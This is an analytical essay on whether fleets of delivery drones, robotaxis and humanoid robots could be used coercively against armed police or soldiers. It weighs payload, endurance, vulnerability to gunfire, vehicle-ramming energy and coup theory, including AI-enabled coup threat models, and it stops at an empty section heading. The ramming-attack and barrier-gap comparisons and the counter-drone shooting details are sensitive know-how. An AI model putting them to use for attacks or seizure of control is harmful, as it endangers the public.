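# How delivery drones, robotaxis and humanoid robots would fare against armed police and soldiers

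## The sceptical argument and the machines it is about

Several companies now run fleets of vehicles in public spaces with no driver or pilot aboard. Delivery drones bring parcels and medicines to people's homes, and robotaxis carry paying passengers. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage, though at least one manufacturer plans to build millions of them. A company can send new software to every machine in its fleet, so some writers on artificial intelligence and political power ask whether the owner of a large fleet would have a ready-made army. Sceptics reply that the machines are weak and that police officers or soldiers would easily defeat them.

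RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) states the fear most boldly. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, argues that the same general-purpose machine can do civilian and military work. A humanoid that stocks a warehouse today could patrol a perimeter or support troops tomorrow, given "new software and the right equipment". A software update would replace the months of training that human recruits need. An economy that ran on robots would need millions or tens of millions of them, which RethinkX considers a larger latent force than any human army in history, already spread across the country. Governments might also use force more readily if they risked only machines.

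RethinkX concedes much of this in the same article. It explains that "army" here means the capacity for one, and that combat use "still requires weaponization, hardening, secure command-and-control", none of which a warehouse robot has. The article also draws an analogy with American car plants, which turned to building tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. But the cars already on the road did not become tanks, so the precedent supports a claim about factories and offers little evidence about re-tasking machines already at work.

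RethinkX is also writing about nations. A nation that re-tasks its robots already has soldiers to fight alongside them. A company that defied its government would have to face the government's soldiers with its robots, so every weakness of the machines would put it at a disadvantage.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors on an earnings call that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without a "strong influence" over it. AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) dates the call to 22 October 2025. According to Futurism, he wanted shareholders to approve a pay package worth up to $1 trillion, with a million robotaxis and a million humanoids among its targets, and sought to raise his stake from 13 to 25 per cent. The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* puts his demand at 20 per cent or more.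 Futurism asked whether he meant soldiers, but nothing in the reported words shows that he did. The remark is better evidence that an owner regards control over a future fleet as worth bargaining for.

### The argument in steps

No author appears to have set out the sceptical reply in full, so the version below combines objections that different people raise separately.

1. The machines have a small payload, meaning the mass they can carry beyond their own structure and battery.
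2. They have no armour, so ordinary firearms can disable them.
3. Their endurance is short: they soon have to stop and recharge or swap batteries.
4. They depend on radio links, and defenders can jam these by drowning the signal in stronger noise.
5. They move predictably, along known routes and under rules such as stopping for people.
6. Trained security forces would therefore defeat them easily.
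7. The fleet therefore gives its owner no coercive power, that is, no power to make others comply by threatening force.

Steps 1 to 5 describe a single machine, but step 6 is about a fleet and step 7 is about politics. The sceptic therefore also has to assume that a thousand weak machines are about as easy to beat as one, and that force is useful to its owner only if it wins a fight. If either assumption is wrong, the conclusion could be false even if all five premises are true.

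The published work closest to this argument is *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from RAND, an American policy research institute. It warns against making too much of a Ukrainian attack in which robots took an enemy position. Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks and cannot cross much of what a soldier can climb, jump or wade through. Most also need a constant control link, which jamming, weather or terrain can break. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range and a blast can cut it. The remaining option is onboard autonomy, where the robot senses, decides and moves using only its own computer. RAND considers driving across a battlefield at least as hard as driving through London. It expects robots to keep hauling supplies, evacuating the wounded and clearing mines for the foreseeable future, but not to replace infantry.

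This is good support for premise 4, at least for machines that a person steers from a distance. The rest applies less well to a city. RAND is discussing military vehicles that attack dug-in troops over broken ground, and it remarks that "not all enemy strongpoints are built at the end of paved driveways", but ministries, police stations and television studios can generally be reached by paved road. The comparison with self-driving taxis also supports the opposite conclusion, because a company whose cars already drive themselves around a city has solved, for that city, much of the problem that RAND thinks will hold military robots back.

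There is little evidence of how humanoids perform in combat. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, which relays a CNBC report, describes two robots that the American firm Foundation Future Industries sent to Ukraine in February 2026. They mostly did logistical work in dangerous areas, and the trial found limits to real deployment. Two robots are a tiny sample, but the maker intended them for soldiering, and a household or factory model would presumably have done no better.

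Other authors also doubt that a company could challenge a state today. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that at present anyone who tried to build a private army would attract notice, and that the authorities would shut the project down long before it rivalled a national military. Tom Davidson, one of the paper's three authors, says in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that he knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own fighter planes to seize power. He explains that the planes need pilots, who are trained by the military and committed to the rule of law, and that several rival suppliers would also have to conspire. Davidson expects autonomous weapons to remove the need for pilots, and thinks that a few AI companies might come to dominate the supply. A sceptic can fairly use these points,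 but they concern secrecy and loyalty, and would apply equally if the robots were strong.

Hardly anyone who worries about corporate power in print claims that delivery drones or household robots, just as they are, would beat an army. In Forethought's scenario, the company's general-purpose robots do no fighting and instead manufacture small attack drones. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) comes closer to the claim. In one of its fictional scenarios, robotics firms can defend themselves with their fleets, and civil wars break out between companies and governments. Even there, the capability is "ambiguous and hotly debated", and a biological weapon that one firm develops in desperation finally kills most people. The sceptic's numbered argument easily refutes the literal reading of RethinkX's title, but assessing the more careful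 versions of the fear requires a closer look at the machines.

### Drones, robotaxis and humanoids

A delivery drone is a small electric aircraft that takes a parcel, a meal or a box of medicines from a shop or depot to a customer. Some designs fly on rotors alone. Others also have wings, which save battery by holding the aircraft up in forward flight, and use the rotors to take off, land and hover. Many lower the goods on a line instead of landing at the customer's end. The drone finds its position mainly from satellite signals, with help from motion sensors and cameras. It follows a route planned by the operator's software, usually below about 120 metres, the normal ceiling for small drones in the United States and Europe. A remote pilot watches several aircraft on a screen, rather than steering each one by hand, and can tell any of them to wait, turn back or land. Other staff load the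 parcels and look after the batteries, so the fleet depends on people at fixed sites.

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers without a driver. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, equips its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and the car's software compares their readings with a detailed map. Tesla relies on cameras. Both companies put the computer that drives inside the car, which makes robotaxis the most familiar working example of onboard autonomy. Robotaxis still need occasional human help. When a Waymo car's software cannot interpret a scene, such as a road crew waving traffic through a closed lane, it sends a request to a remote employee, who looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or proposes a path. The car's software then carries out the manoeuvre. Other workers charge the cars,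 clean them and fetch the ones that get stuck. According to Tesla's account, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), its newer service had covered nearly two million miles without a supervising human by October 2026 and had just added the Cybercab, a car designed as a taxi, to its fleet in Austin, Texas.

Humanoid robots are meant for places built for people, with stairs, door handles and shelves at chest height. They use cameras to track their surroundings and sensors in the joints and torso to track how their bodies are moving. A walking robot has to correct its balance constantly, so it is likely to fall over if it loses power, whereas a car rolls to a halt.

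Musk was talking about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. Antena 3's *Secretul din spatele lui Optimus, robotul care ar putea schimba lumea*, a Romanian summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes a machine almost 1.80 metres tall that practised sorting Lego bricks, folding laundry and using a drill. Engineers often controlled it remotely at public events. When robots fell during training walks through the company's buildings, engineers had to lift them with special cranes. Tesla was still building each robot by hand then, and some of this may have improved since. An employee who advises a robotaxi answers one question while the car does the driving, but an engineer who controls a humanoid's movements supplies the skill itself, so a fleet that works this way needs roughly one trained person for every active machine.

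Production has only just begun. Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, a running dossier on Tesla's announcements, reports that the first production-quality robots came off the line in Fremont, California, in the autumn of 2026. Tesla has not published how many it has made, expects the first deliveries to outside companies towards the end of 2027, and calls the hand the hardest part to get right. It designed the Fremont line for a million robots a year. Musk hopes to reach 20,000 a week, about the same rate, but says this will take at least a year and perhaps longer. Futurism noted in 2025 that he was already far behind an earlier goal of 5,000 robots for that year. RethinkX has humanoids in mind, but no large fleet of them exists yet, and the robotaxis that do operate in large numbers have no hands.

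### Which opponent, and what counts as defeat

"Security forces" covers people with very different equipment, so a claim that is obviously true of an army brigade may be false of the two police officers who arrive in the first ten minutes. Patrol officers would normally be the first to meet a misbehaving machine. They carry handguns in the United States and no firearms in most of Britain, and few have any way to bring down a drone other than shooting at it. Specialist police units have rifles, armoured vehicles, bomb-disposal robots and, in some forces, counter-drone equipment, but there are few such teams and they take time to arrive. Armed forces have jammers, heavy weapons and people who have trained against drones, but they are stationed in barracks and in most democracies need legal authority before they can act at home.

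"Defeat" is also ambiguous, and can mean three things here. The first is disabling one machine, which the sceptic has good reason to think defenders can do, since a well-placed bullet or a parked lorry is usually enough. The second is stopping a fleet. Defenders would have to disable machines repeatedly, in many places, faster than the owner can send more, although it may be much easier if they can arrest the people who run the fleet or cut the power to its depots. The third is denying the owner an objective, and step 7 depends on this meaning.

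A force's success in battle doesn't determine whether it achieves its objective. In June 2023 the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent a column towards Moscow, then called it off without getting what he wanted, even though nobody had destroyed his force. A fleet, on the other hand, might lose every machine it sends out and still serve its owner, if he only needed to delay a police raid until his staff had finished something inside.

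Davidson's account of ordinary coups in the AXRP interview shows why this matters for a whole state. He draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds by making every unit expect it to succeed. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so they side with whoever seems to have won already. Plotters take a radio station, announce that the generals are with them and occupy a few important buildings. When nobody resists, the other units conclude that the coup has succeeded. Davidson thinks that a tenth of an army could carry out a coup this way, even if most of the rest privately preferred the old government.

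Robots probably could not play the part of that tenth. Singh's mechanism works because officers believe that their fellow officers have changed sides. A crowd of delivery robots around a ministry would give them no reason to believe that, and might well unite them. The theory therefore also gives the sceptic some support, for reasons unrelated to batteries or armour.

### Unmodified, reprogrammed and converted machines

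Most disagreement about robot armies comes from people picturing different machines. An unmodified machine has the same hardware and software as in civilian service. A reprogrammed machine has the same hardware, but its owner has changed the software, for example so that it no longer stops for people. A converted machine also has hardware that its owner has altered for fighting. The five premises are stronger for some of these machines than for others.

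| Premise | Unmodified | Reprogrammed | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small payload | Holds for drones and humanoids, less so for cars | Same | Same limit, and each added part uses some of it |
| 2. No armour | Holds | Holds | Owner can add some, at a cost in payload and endurance |
| 3. Short endurance | Holds for drones and humanoids, less so for cars | Software can ration the battery but not enlarge it | A bigger battery helps and adds weight |
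| 4. Jammable links | Depends on the machine's onboard autonomy | Weaker if new software needs the link less | Owner can also change the link |
| 5. Predictable movement | Holds | May fail | May fail |

Software can undo premise 5 and part of premise 4, but it can do almost nothing about the other three. This limits what "a software update", a phrase used throughout this debate, could achieve. A separate RAND paper warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The warning is more about a hostile AI than a disloyal owner, and it applies only if the robots combine very capable AI with high mobility, dexterous hands and powerful onboard computers. The paper expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

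Musk used the same phrase on the October 2025 call, when he said that millions of Teslas already on the road would become fully self-driving "with a software update" (CapEdge, *TSLA*, 2025). A year later Tesla was still selling the system in customers' cars as FSD Supervised, which means that a human driver has to watch it. Sending an update takes minutes, but writing software that works can take years. Removing a behaviour, such as stopping for a pedestrian, is far easier than adding a skill, such as searching a building whose occupants are trying to stop the search. An owner in a hurry could probably manage only the first, so the most immediate concern is a machine reprogrammed to do its ordinary job with fewer safeguards.

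Some robots have already been converted into weapons. Fortune (2023) reports that defence contractors and a few hobbyists fixed remote-controlled guns to robots, and that six leading manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics, responded in late 2022 by publicly opposing the arming of their products. RethinkX points to US Marine Corps tests of armed four-legged robots, and to armies that have modified commercial robots from the Chinese maker Unitree without its approval. A manufacturer's disapproval evidently does not stop others from converting its robots, and it offers no protection if the manufacturer converts them itself. But these examples involve small numbers of four-legged robots, mostly in the hands of armies and their suppliers, and none shows a company converting a civilian fleet.

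Converting the machines would take parts, workshops, time and either loyal staff or robots able to do the work. A company that ordered weapon mounts for fifty thousand machines would also find it hard to keep the order secret. Forethought's point that private armies attract notice applies fully here, at least while people still do the work. A firm that had converted two hundred of its hundred thousand robots would have a fighting force of two hundred. RethinkX's argument combines the speed of reprogramming with the military strength of conversion, but only reprogramming could reach every machine in an afternoon.

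## Payload, speed and endurance

Anyone can check two of the sceptic's premises, the small payload and the short endurance, against figures that makers and regulators publish. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve commercial drone delivery services, gives the loaded weight, package weight and cruising speed of eleven models in its *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026). Ranges for the three drones in the table below come from the FAA's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Zipline International Inc. Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2025), which covers Seattle; the consultancy ESA's noise study, *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025); and the trade site DroneXL's comparison of regulatory filings, *Four delivery drones, one table* (2026).

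The figures for humanoids are mostly manufacturers' claims, which probably describe favourable conditions. Boston Dynamics (2026) gives the mass and running time of its factory robot Atlas, and The Decoder gives the weight it can lift repeatedly. The figures for Figure 03, a robot for homes and factories from the American company Figure, come from nextpit's *Figure 03*. The figures for the H2 come from its Chinese maker, Unitree, and from *Unitree H2*, a manual from the reseller MyBotShop. The robotaxi rows give rounded figures for the production cars that Waymo and Tesla have turned into taxis, excluding the sensors Waymo adds.

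| Machine | Mass | Payload | Speed | Range or running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline P2 (drone) | 29 kg loaded | 3.6 kg | 76 km/h | 16 km from its base |
| Wing Hummingbird 8000-A (drone) | 11 kg loaded | 3 kg | 94 km/h | about 10 km from its base |
| Amazon MK30 (drone) | 38 kg loaded | 2.3 kg | 108 km/h | 12 km from its base |
| Waymo's Jaguar I-Pace (robotaxi) | about 2,200 kg | about 450 kg | over 160 km/h if software allows | about 380 km |
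| Tesla Model Y (robotaxi) | about 2,000 kg | about 400 kg | over 160 km/h if software allows | about 500 km |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas (humanoid) | 90 kg | 30 kg repeatedly | – | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting |
| Figure 03 (humanoid) | 60 kg | 20 kg | 4 km/h | up to 5 hours |
| Unitree H2 (humanoid) | 70 kg | 7 kg, briefly 15 kg | under 7 km/h | about 3 hours |

Some of these figures vary by source. Zipline advertises a cruising speed of 113 km/h for the P2, about 50% faster than the typical speed in the regulator's filing. MyBotShop lists the H2's peak payload as 21 kg, while Unitree gives 15 kg. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the argument.

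Delivery drones carry small payloads. Amazon's drone weighs 38 kg and delivers 2.3 kg of goods, about 6 per cent of the total weight, while the figure for Wing's drone is 27 per cent. Armies have made payloads of this size lethal, but an unmodified delivery drone carries only goods such as a meal or a box of pills.

An infantry soldier often carries 30 kg or more for hours, and Atlas is the only humanoid that comes near that. A robot's arm is also weaker than its size suggests. Unitree lists a torque of 120 newton-metres for its robot's strongest arm joint and an arm length of 0.69 metres. At full stretch, the arm can therefore push up with about 174 newtons, enough to hold 18 kg, including part of its own weight. Holding a heavy object also heats the motors, roughly with the square of the force, so the arm can hold 15 kg briefly but only 7 kg for long. These limits would stop a humanoid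 from carrying a soldier's full kit, but a converted one could still hold a rifle, which weighs less than 7 kg.

Speed is a plainer weakness. People usually walk at about 5 km/h, so anyone who is free to leave can outwalk Figure 03.

### Why flight uses so much energy

A drone that hovers has to hold up its whole weight by pushing air downwards. The upward force equals the mass of air it moves each second multiplied by the speed it gives that air. It can get the same force from a lot of air moving slowly or a little air moving fast. But the energy that goes into the air grows with the square of the speed, so moving a lot of air slowly is cheaper. This is why helicopters have such long blades, and why a compact drone with small rotors drains its battery quickly. The standard formula for the power needed is

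P = (mg)^1.5 / (η√(2ρA))

P is the electrical power in watts, and m is the total mass in kilograms, including battery and payload. The acceleration due to gravity, g, is 9.81 metres per second squared. A is the total area the rotors sweep, in square metres, and ρ is the density of air, about 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre at sea level. The efficiency, η, is the share of the battery's power left after losses in the electronics, motors and blades.

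An illustrative 20 kg craft has 1.5 square metres of rotor area, an efficiency of 0.6 and 0.8 kilowatt-hours of usable battery. It weighs 196 newtons, so by the formula it needs about 2.4 kilowatts to hover, roughly what an electric kettle uses, and the battery lasts 20 minutes. Adding a 2.5 kg parcel raises the mass by an eighth but the power by almost a fifth, to 2.85 kilowatts, which cuts the hovering time to about 17 minutes.

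Flight time grows more slowly than battery size, because the drone has to lift the battery too. If the owner doubles a 4 kg battery, the drone weighs 24 kg without cargo and needs 3.1 kilowatts. It can then fly for about 31 minutes, rather than the 40 it would manage if the extra battery weighed nothing. The extra battery also weighs more than the maximum payload of any drone in the table, so the owner would have to fit it in place of the cargo or strengthen the aircraft.

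Wings greatly reduce the power a drone needs in forward flight, because the motors only have to overcome air resistance. If the wing produces eight times as much lift as drag, a reasonable guess for a small aircraft that also has to carry lifting rotors, the same 20 kg craft needs about 1 kilowatt to fly at 25 metres per second, less than half the power it needs to hover. Its battery would last 47 minutes and take it about 70 kilometres.

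Real designs show the same pattern. The drones on the FAA list that fly on rotors alone cruise at 50 to 57 km/h, while the winged models from Amazon, Wing and Zipline reach 76 km/h or more. Zipline says its older P1, a small aeroplane that cannot hover, can fly a round trip of over 190 kilometres, against 39 kilometres one way for the newer P2. But the P1 carries only about 1.8 kg, and it needs a launcher to take off and a wire to catch it when it returns, as the FAA's *Reevaluation of the Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) describes. This means it cannot land on a roof and take off again.

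Operators of the hybrid designs keep vertical flight short because it uses the most power. ESA gives the vertical phases of an Amazon delivery as 15 seconds to climb from the pad, 27 to descend over the garden, 4 to drop the parcel, 30 to climb again and 35 to land. Together they take under two minutes of a round trip that lasts about 16 minutes at full range. Zipline's P2 hovers for about 75 seconds over each customer.

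This works well for delivering parcels but not for controlling a place. A drone watching a ministry's front door would need to stay there, and wings don't help a drone hover. If the illustrative craft spends two minutes flying out and two flying back, it has 16 minutes over the target. If it then needs an hour to recharge, each cycle takes 80 minutes, so the owner needs five drones to keep one overhead. A winged drone could stay longer by circling, but its view would be less steady. Fast battery swaps would also reduce the number of drones needed, if people were still at the base to do them.

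Short range is a smaller handicap than short hovering time, because the drones start from many sites. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2025) lets Zipline set up as many as 75 sites around Dallas and Fort Worth, with up to 500 docks where drones can charge or load. Zipline has proposed the same number of sites for Seattle, in an operating area of about 9,000 square kilometres. If it spread them evenly, neighbouring sites would be about 11 kilometres apart, well within the P2's reach. The FAA expects that drones may make longer trips by recharging at bases along the way. Such a network could bring drones from across a city to one district within an hour or two, even though each has a radius of only 16 kilometres. However, the authorities would know where the sites were and could cut their power.

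### What drains a humanoid's battery

A humanoid's battery lasts only a few hours, even though the robot does not have to push air downwards to stay up. Little of the energy goes into useful work. Figure 03 has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery, according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*. A perfectly efficient robot could use that energy to lift a 30 kg box by one metre about 28,000 times. Figure claims five hours of running time, which implies an average draw of 460 watts. Unitree claims about three hours for the H2's 0.97 kilowatt-hour battery, which implies about 320 watts.

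Some of this power runs the electronics, so onboard autonomy reduces a robot's endurance. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists a runtime of about 90 minutes for the four-legged robot Spot on a 564 watt-hour battery, and three hours with the motors off. Spot's computers, sensors and radios therefore use about 190 watts, half of its average draw in normal use. A humanoid may divide its power differently, but its computers can also use a substantial amount. Unitree sells a version of the H2 with an Nvidia computer that can draw up to 130 watts.

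Standing also uses energy. A person can straighten their knees and let the bones carry the weight, but many humanoids keep their knees slightly bent so that they can react to a push. Their motors then draw current to hold the joints in place, and this current turns into heat even when the robot is still. Walking takes more energy because the motors must swing each leg forward, stop it and catch the body's weight at every step. Lifting adds to this, which explains why Boston Dynamics gives Atlas's running time as four hours, but two for heavy work. A humanoid struggling with people would probably last closer to two hours.

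### How many robots it takes to guard a door

Suppose the owner wants one robot at a particular door at all times. The number of robots per post is

N = (R + C) / (R − T)

where R is the running time on one charge, C is the charging time and T is the time spent walking between the post and the charger, there and back. Figure says its robot charges at 2 kilowatts, so a full charge takes at least 1.15 hours, and somewhat longer in practice because batteries accept less power as they fill. With the charger next to the door, N is 6.15 divided by 5, or 1.23. With the charger 500 metres away, the robot loses 14 minutes per shift to walking and N rises to 1.29. A single post would therefore need two robots, but ten posts that shared their reserves would need only 13. A weaker machine does worse. The X2, a 35 kg humanoid from the Chinese maker AGIBOT, runs for two hours and charges for an hour and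 a half, so ten posts would need 18.

Robots that can change their own batteries need almost no spare robots to cover for them. Boston Dynamics says Atlas does this in under three minutes and can work around the clock. The owner instead needs about 14 batteries for every ten robots, if each battery takes an hour and a half to charge.

On these figures, short endurance is a smaller disadvantage for robot guards than it sounds, because human guards also work in shifts. A week has 168 hours and a guard typically works about 40 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes more than four people, and usually five once the employer allows for holidays and illness. A building's owner would need fewer robots than human guards for each door. Breakdowns and falls would raise the number of robots, but they would have to be very frequent to raise it to five.

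The sceptic has a stronger case if someone cuts the electricity. With 13 robots in rotation, the batteries would be about half full on average, enough to cover ten posts for a little over three hours. Human guards with some food and water can stay in a dark building for a day or two. Robots could save charge by sitting down and switching off their motors, but they could do little guarding that way, and Spot's figures suggest that it might only double the time. However, ten robots at 460 watts each use less than 5 kilowatts, which a portable generator can supply. An owner who had prepared for a siege could therefore keep them running as long as the fuel lasted, but robots sent out across the city, away from their chargers, would run out of power the same day.

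### The robotaxi as the exception

A robotaxi's wheels support its weight using almost no energy, unlike a drone's rotors or a humanoid robot's legs. The I-Pace's battery holds about 90 kilowatt-hours, as much as the batteries of 39 Figure robots. Its range of 380 kilometres amounts to about 15 hours of driving at a city average of 25 km/h. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, claimed up to 16 hours on a charge when it unveiled its purpose-built vehicle in 2020. A parked car uses much less energy and could stay in place for days if it switched off most of its sensors. A robotaxi can also carry four passengers or several hundred kilograms of goods.

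The difference is even greater in a collision. Kinetic energy is half an object's mass multiplied by the square of its speed. A robotaxi weighing 2,300 kg with its sensors and a passenger has about 220 kilojoules at 50 km/h. A 20 kg drone at 25 metres per second has about 6 kilojoules. A 60 kg humanoid at 2 metres per second has 120 joules and hits no harder than a person walking briskly into someone. The car has some 35 times as much energy as the drone and more than 1,800 times as much as the humanoid.

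The figure for the humanoid may soon be out of date. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) reports that Unitree released a video in August 2026 of a prototype that the company says can run at 12.66 metres per second, faster than any human sprinter. A 60 kg robot at that speed would have almost 5 kilojoules of kinetic energy, about as much as the drone. But the video comes from the manufacturer, and Unitree acknowledges that the prototype still needs a lot of improvement. Even if the claim is right, the car would have more than 40 times as much energy as the robot.

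Injury depends on more than energy. A pistol bullet carries only about 500 joules and kills because it delivers them to a very small area. A falling drone can also kill someone it hits on the head. Energy is a better guide to what a machine can push through or knock over, and to how many people it can injure before it stops.

Attacks by human drivers show how much harm a vehicle can do on a crowded street. In December 2024 a man drove a rented BMW, a car somewhat lighter than a robotaxi, through the Christmas market in Magdeburg, Germany, killing six people and injuring about 300. Less than two weeks later an attacker in an electric pickup truck killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans. In both attacks the victims died from being hit by the vehicle, not from any payload it carried. The 2016 attack in Nice, which killed 86 people, is a poorer comparison because the driver used a 19-tonne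 lorry. These comparisons apply only to reprogrammed robotaxis, since an unmodified one stops for people.

Barriers are very effective against this threat where they exist. When attackers drove a Jeep at the terminal of Glasgow Airport in 2007, security posts at the entrance stopped it, and the only person who died was one of the attackers. In Times Square in 2017, a driver killed one person and injured about 20 on the pavement before steel posts stopped his car. A common American barrier test uses a 6.8-tonne truck at 80 km/h, which has about 1,700 kilojoules of kinetic energy. A robotaxi at 100 km/h has roughly 890 kilojoules, so a barrier that passes the test should stop it with a wide margin.

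Most streets have no such barriers, and those that exist can have gaps. The attacker in Magdeburg entered through an opening left for emergency vehicles, and New Orleans was replacing its street barriers when the attack happened there. German and French police now routinely close gaps at large events by parking heavy lorries across them. This works for a festival or a ministry, but no city has enough lorries to close every road. A state could protect its important buildings from hostile robotaxis fairly easily but would have much more trouble protecting pedestrians. Killing pedestrians would not give the robotaxis' owner control of a ministry, although the threat of it might occupy a great many police.

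The payload premise fits delivery drones well and humanoids in part. The endurance premise fits both when they are far from a charger, but it is much weaker for humanoids guarding a building with its own power supply. Neither premise fits robotaxis. This also helps the other machines, because some companies own more than one kind. Tesla builds cars and humanoids, and Amazon has delivery drones and the robotaxi company Zoox. A humanoid that would need three hours to walk across a city on its own battery could ride there in a robotaxi and arrive with a full charge.

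## Bodies without armour

The sceptic's second premise is that ordinary firearms can disable these machines because they have no armour. The machines do lack armour, and a drone could not carry much. A steel body-armour plate that stops common rifle bullets measures about 25 by 30 cm and weighs over 3 kg, so one plate would use up the whole payload of Wing's drone and protect only a small part of it. A humanoid could wear plates on its chest and back, as soldiers do, but its joints need room to bend and its cameras need a clear view. Only a car could carry enough steel to make much difference. Drones, cars and humanoids also differ in how hard they are to hit and how much damage they can take, and how long each lasts without armour depends on both.

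### What brings a drone down

A delivery drone cannot shield its rotors, because a solid cover would block the air they push. A quadcopter stays level by varying the speeds of its four rotors, so it usually spins out of control if one stops. Amazon's MK30 has six rotors and Wing's aircraft have about a dozen for hovering, so they might survive the loss of one. A hit on the battery or the flight computer is more serious, because every motor depends on them. A drone that loses only its cameras or its satellite receiver can often still land, but it may be unable to navigate.

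Even an accurate shot may not bring down a drone. Pemčák (2026), in *Battlesight zero in context of counter UAV engagement*, a paper from the Czech army's university, estimates that a bullet fired through the circle a rotor sweeps hits a blade only about 15 per cent of the time, and that a single hit on a blade disables the aircraft about 30 per cent of the time. On these figures, a bullet through the rotors has less than a 5 per cent chance of bringing the drone down.

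Experience in Ukraine fits this estimate. Militarnyi's *Shotgun Cartridges for AK Rifles Show Limited Effectiveness Against Drones* describes a DJI Mavic, a popular camera drone, that was hit by an improvised Russian pellet cartridge and soon flew again. According to the blog Isegoria, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade fired several guns and types of ammunition at a small attack drone, and most attempts failed to bring it down, including some that damaged it.

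Attack drones of this type have tough racing frames, whereas many civilian drones have thin plastic shells. Calibre Defence reports that when the Swedish ammunition maker Norma tested cartridges in 2024, an Olympic trap shooter fired at ten drones built to the wartime standard. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well a police officer would do against a delivery drone. A delivery drone is probably easier to damage, but it is many times heavier than an attack quadcopter and often has more rotors. Nobody appears to have published a trial with a delivery drone as the target.

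### Why a small aircraft is hard to hit

In a Czech trial in 2024, people firing rifles while standing hit a drone-shaped silhouette 100 metres away with 14 per cent of their shots. Pemčák's simulation of the same task, which used the spread of shots from very good marksmen, gave 19 per cent. At 14 per cent, someone who fires ten rounds has a 78 per cent chance of hitting at least once, if the shots are independent.

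A real drone is harder to hit because it moves. A rifle bullet takes about an eighth of a second to travel 100 metres, and in that time a drone cruising at 25 metres per second covers 3 metres, more than its own width. The shooter therefore has to aim ahead of it and judge the distance correctly. Paul Schwennesen, an analyst who in May 2026 showed American officers how to shoot at drones, called a hit with one bullet "next to impossible" (U.S. Army's *Fort Leavenworth SAMS students get hands-on counter-drone shotgun demo*). A pistol is even less likely to hit. RAND found in 2008 that New York police officers hit with only 18 per cent of their shots in gunfights, even though their targets were people, usually a short distance away.

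A shotgun improves the odds by firing many pellets at once, often more than a hundred, so the shooter can aim less exactly. The pellets slow down quickly and spread apart, which limits the range. Rem870's *Shotguns vs drones* (2026), by an instructor who trains Ukrainian soldiers, reports reliable results with lead pellets up to about 40 metres. Denser tungsten pellets brought drones down at up to 63 metres. The instructor's longest success with lead, at 70 metres, was a lucky shot in which one pellet cut a motor wire. Burgess (2026), in *Golden Dome's Innermost Layer*, puts the limit at 50 to 100 metres, taking the upper figure from Norma's own research.

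Those distances matter because delivery drones often cruise at about 100 metres, where a shotgun fired from the ground could reach them only with the best ammunition, if at all. Zipline's P2 hovers at roughly that height while it lowers its parcel on a line. A shotgun is more useful for defending a spot that drones have to approach, but Rem870 warns that a disabled drone can travel another 15 to 20 metres through the air, so a late hit may not save the person the drone was heading for.

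Training makes a large difference to how well people hit moving targets. Burgess, a major on the US Air Force's shooting team, quotes the wartime general Curtis LeMay, who recalled that his bomber crews raised their gunnery scores by 300 per cent after practising on clay targets. Burgess complains that the Air Force still teaches people to fire shotguns at stationary targets on the ground. US Marines, however, now practise against drones that fly at more than 145 km/h, sometimes from only 20 metres away, according to Military Times' *Marines train to shoot down combat drones with standard weapons* (2026).

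To make rifles more effective against drones, the US Navy laboratory NSWC Crane (2026) has developed a cartridge whose bullet splits into several pieces as it is fired, giving a spread like a shotgun's. The laboratory claims a 92 per cent success rate against drones in a demonstration, but did not say how far away the drones were or how many shots each one took. DroneXL (2026) gives a range of 50 or 100 metres, depending on the version, for a similar Army cartridge, and notes that a fast attack drone covers the longer distance in about two seconds. A delivery drone at cruising speed would cover the same 100 metres in about four seconds.

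A computer can also time the shot. The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes a rifle sight that tracks the drone, calculates how far ahead to aim and blocks the trigger until the rifle points there. sUAS News' *Dutch Army Tests Smart Shooter's SMASH solution in the Austrian high mountains* (2021), which relays the maker's account, reports that soldiers in a Dutch army trial hit all 67 drone targets with no more than three shots each, at ranges of up to 200 metres. A British officer told Forces News that a trained user can expect to hit with the first round up to 80 per cent of the time.

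These results are far better than the Czech 14 per cent, but an instructor quoted in the U.S. Army's *Drone busting* says that shooters using the sight can wait from a few seconds to two minutes for a good shot. A drone that passes overhead at a height of 100 metres and a speed of 25 metres per second is within 200 metres of the shooter for only about 14 seconds. Burgess estimates that such a rifle costs more than $10,000, against $1,500 for a shotgun.

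### Nets, interceptors, lasers and microwaves

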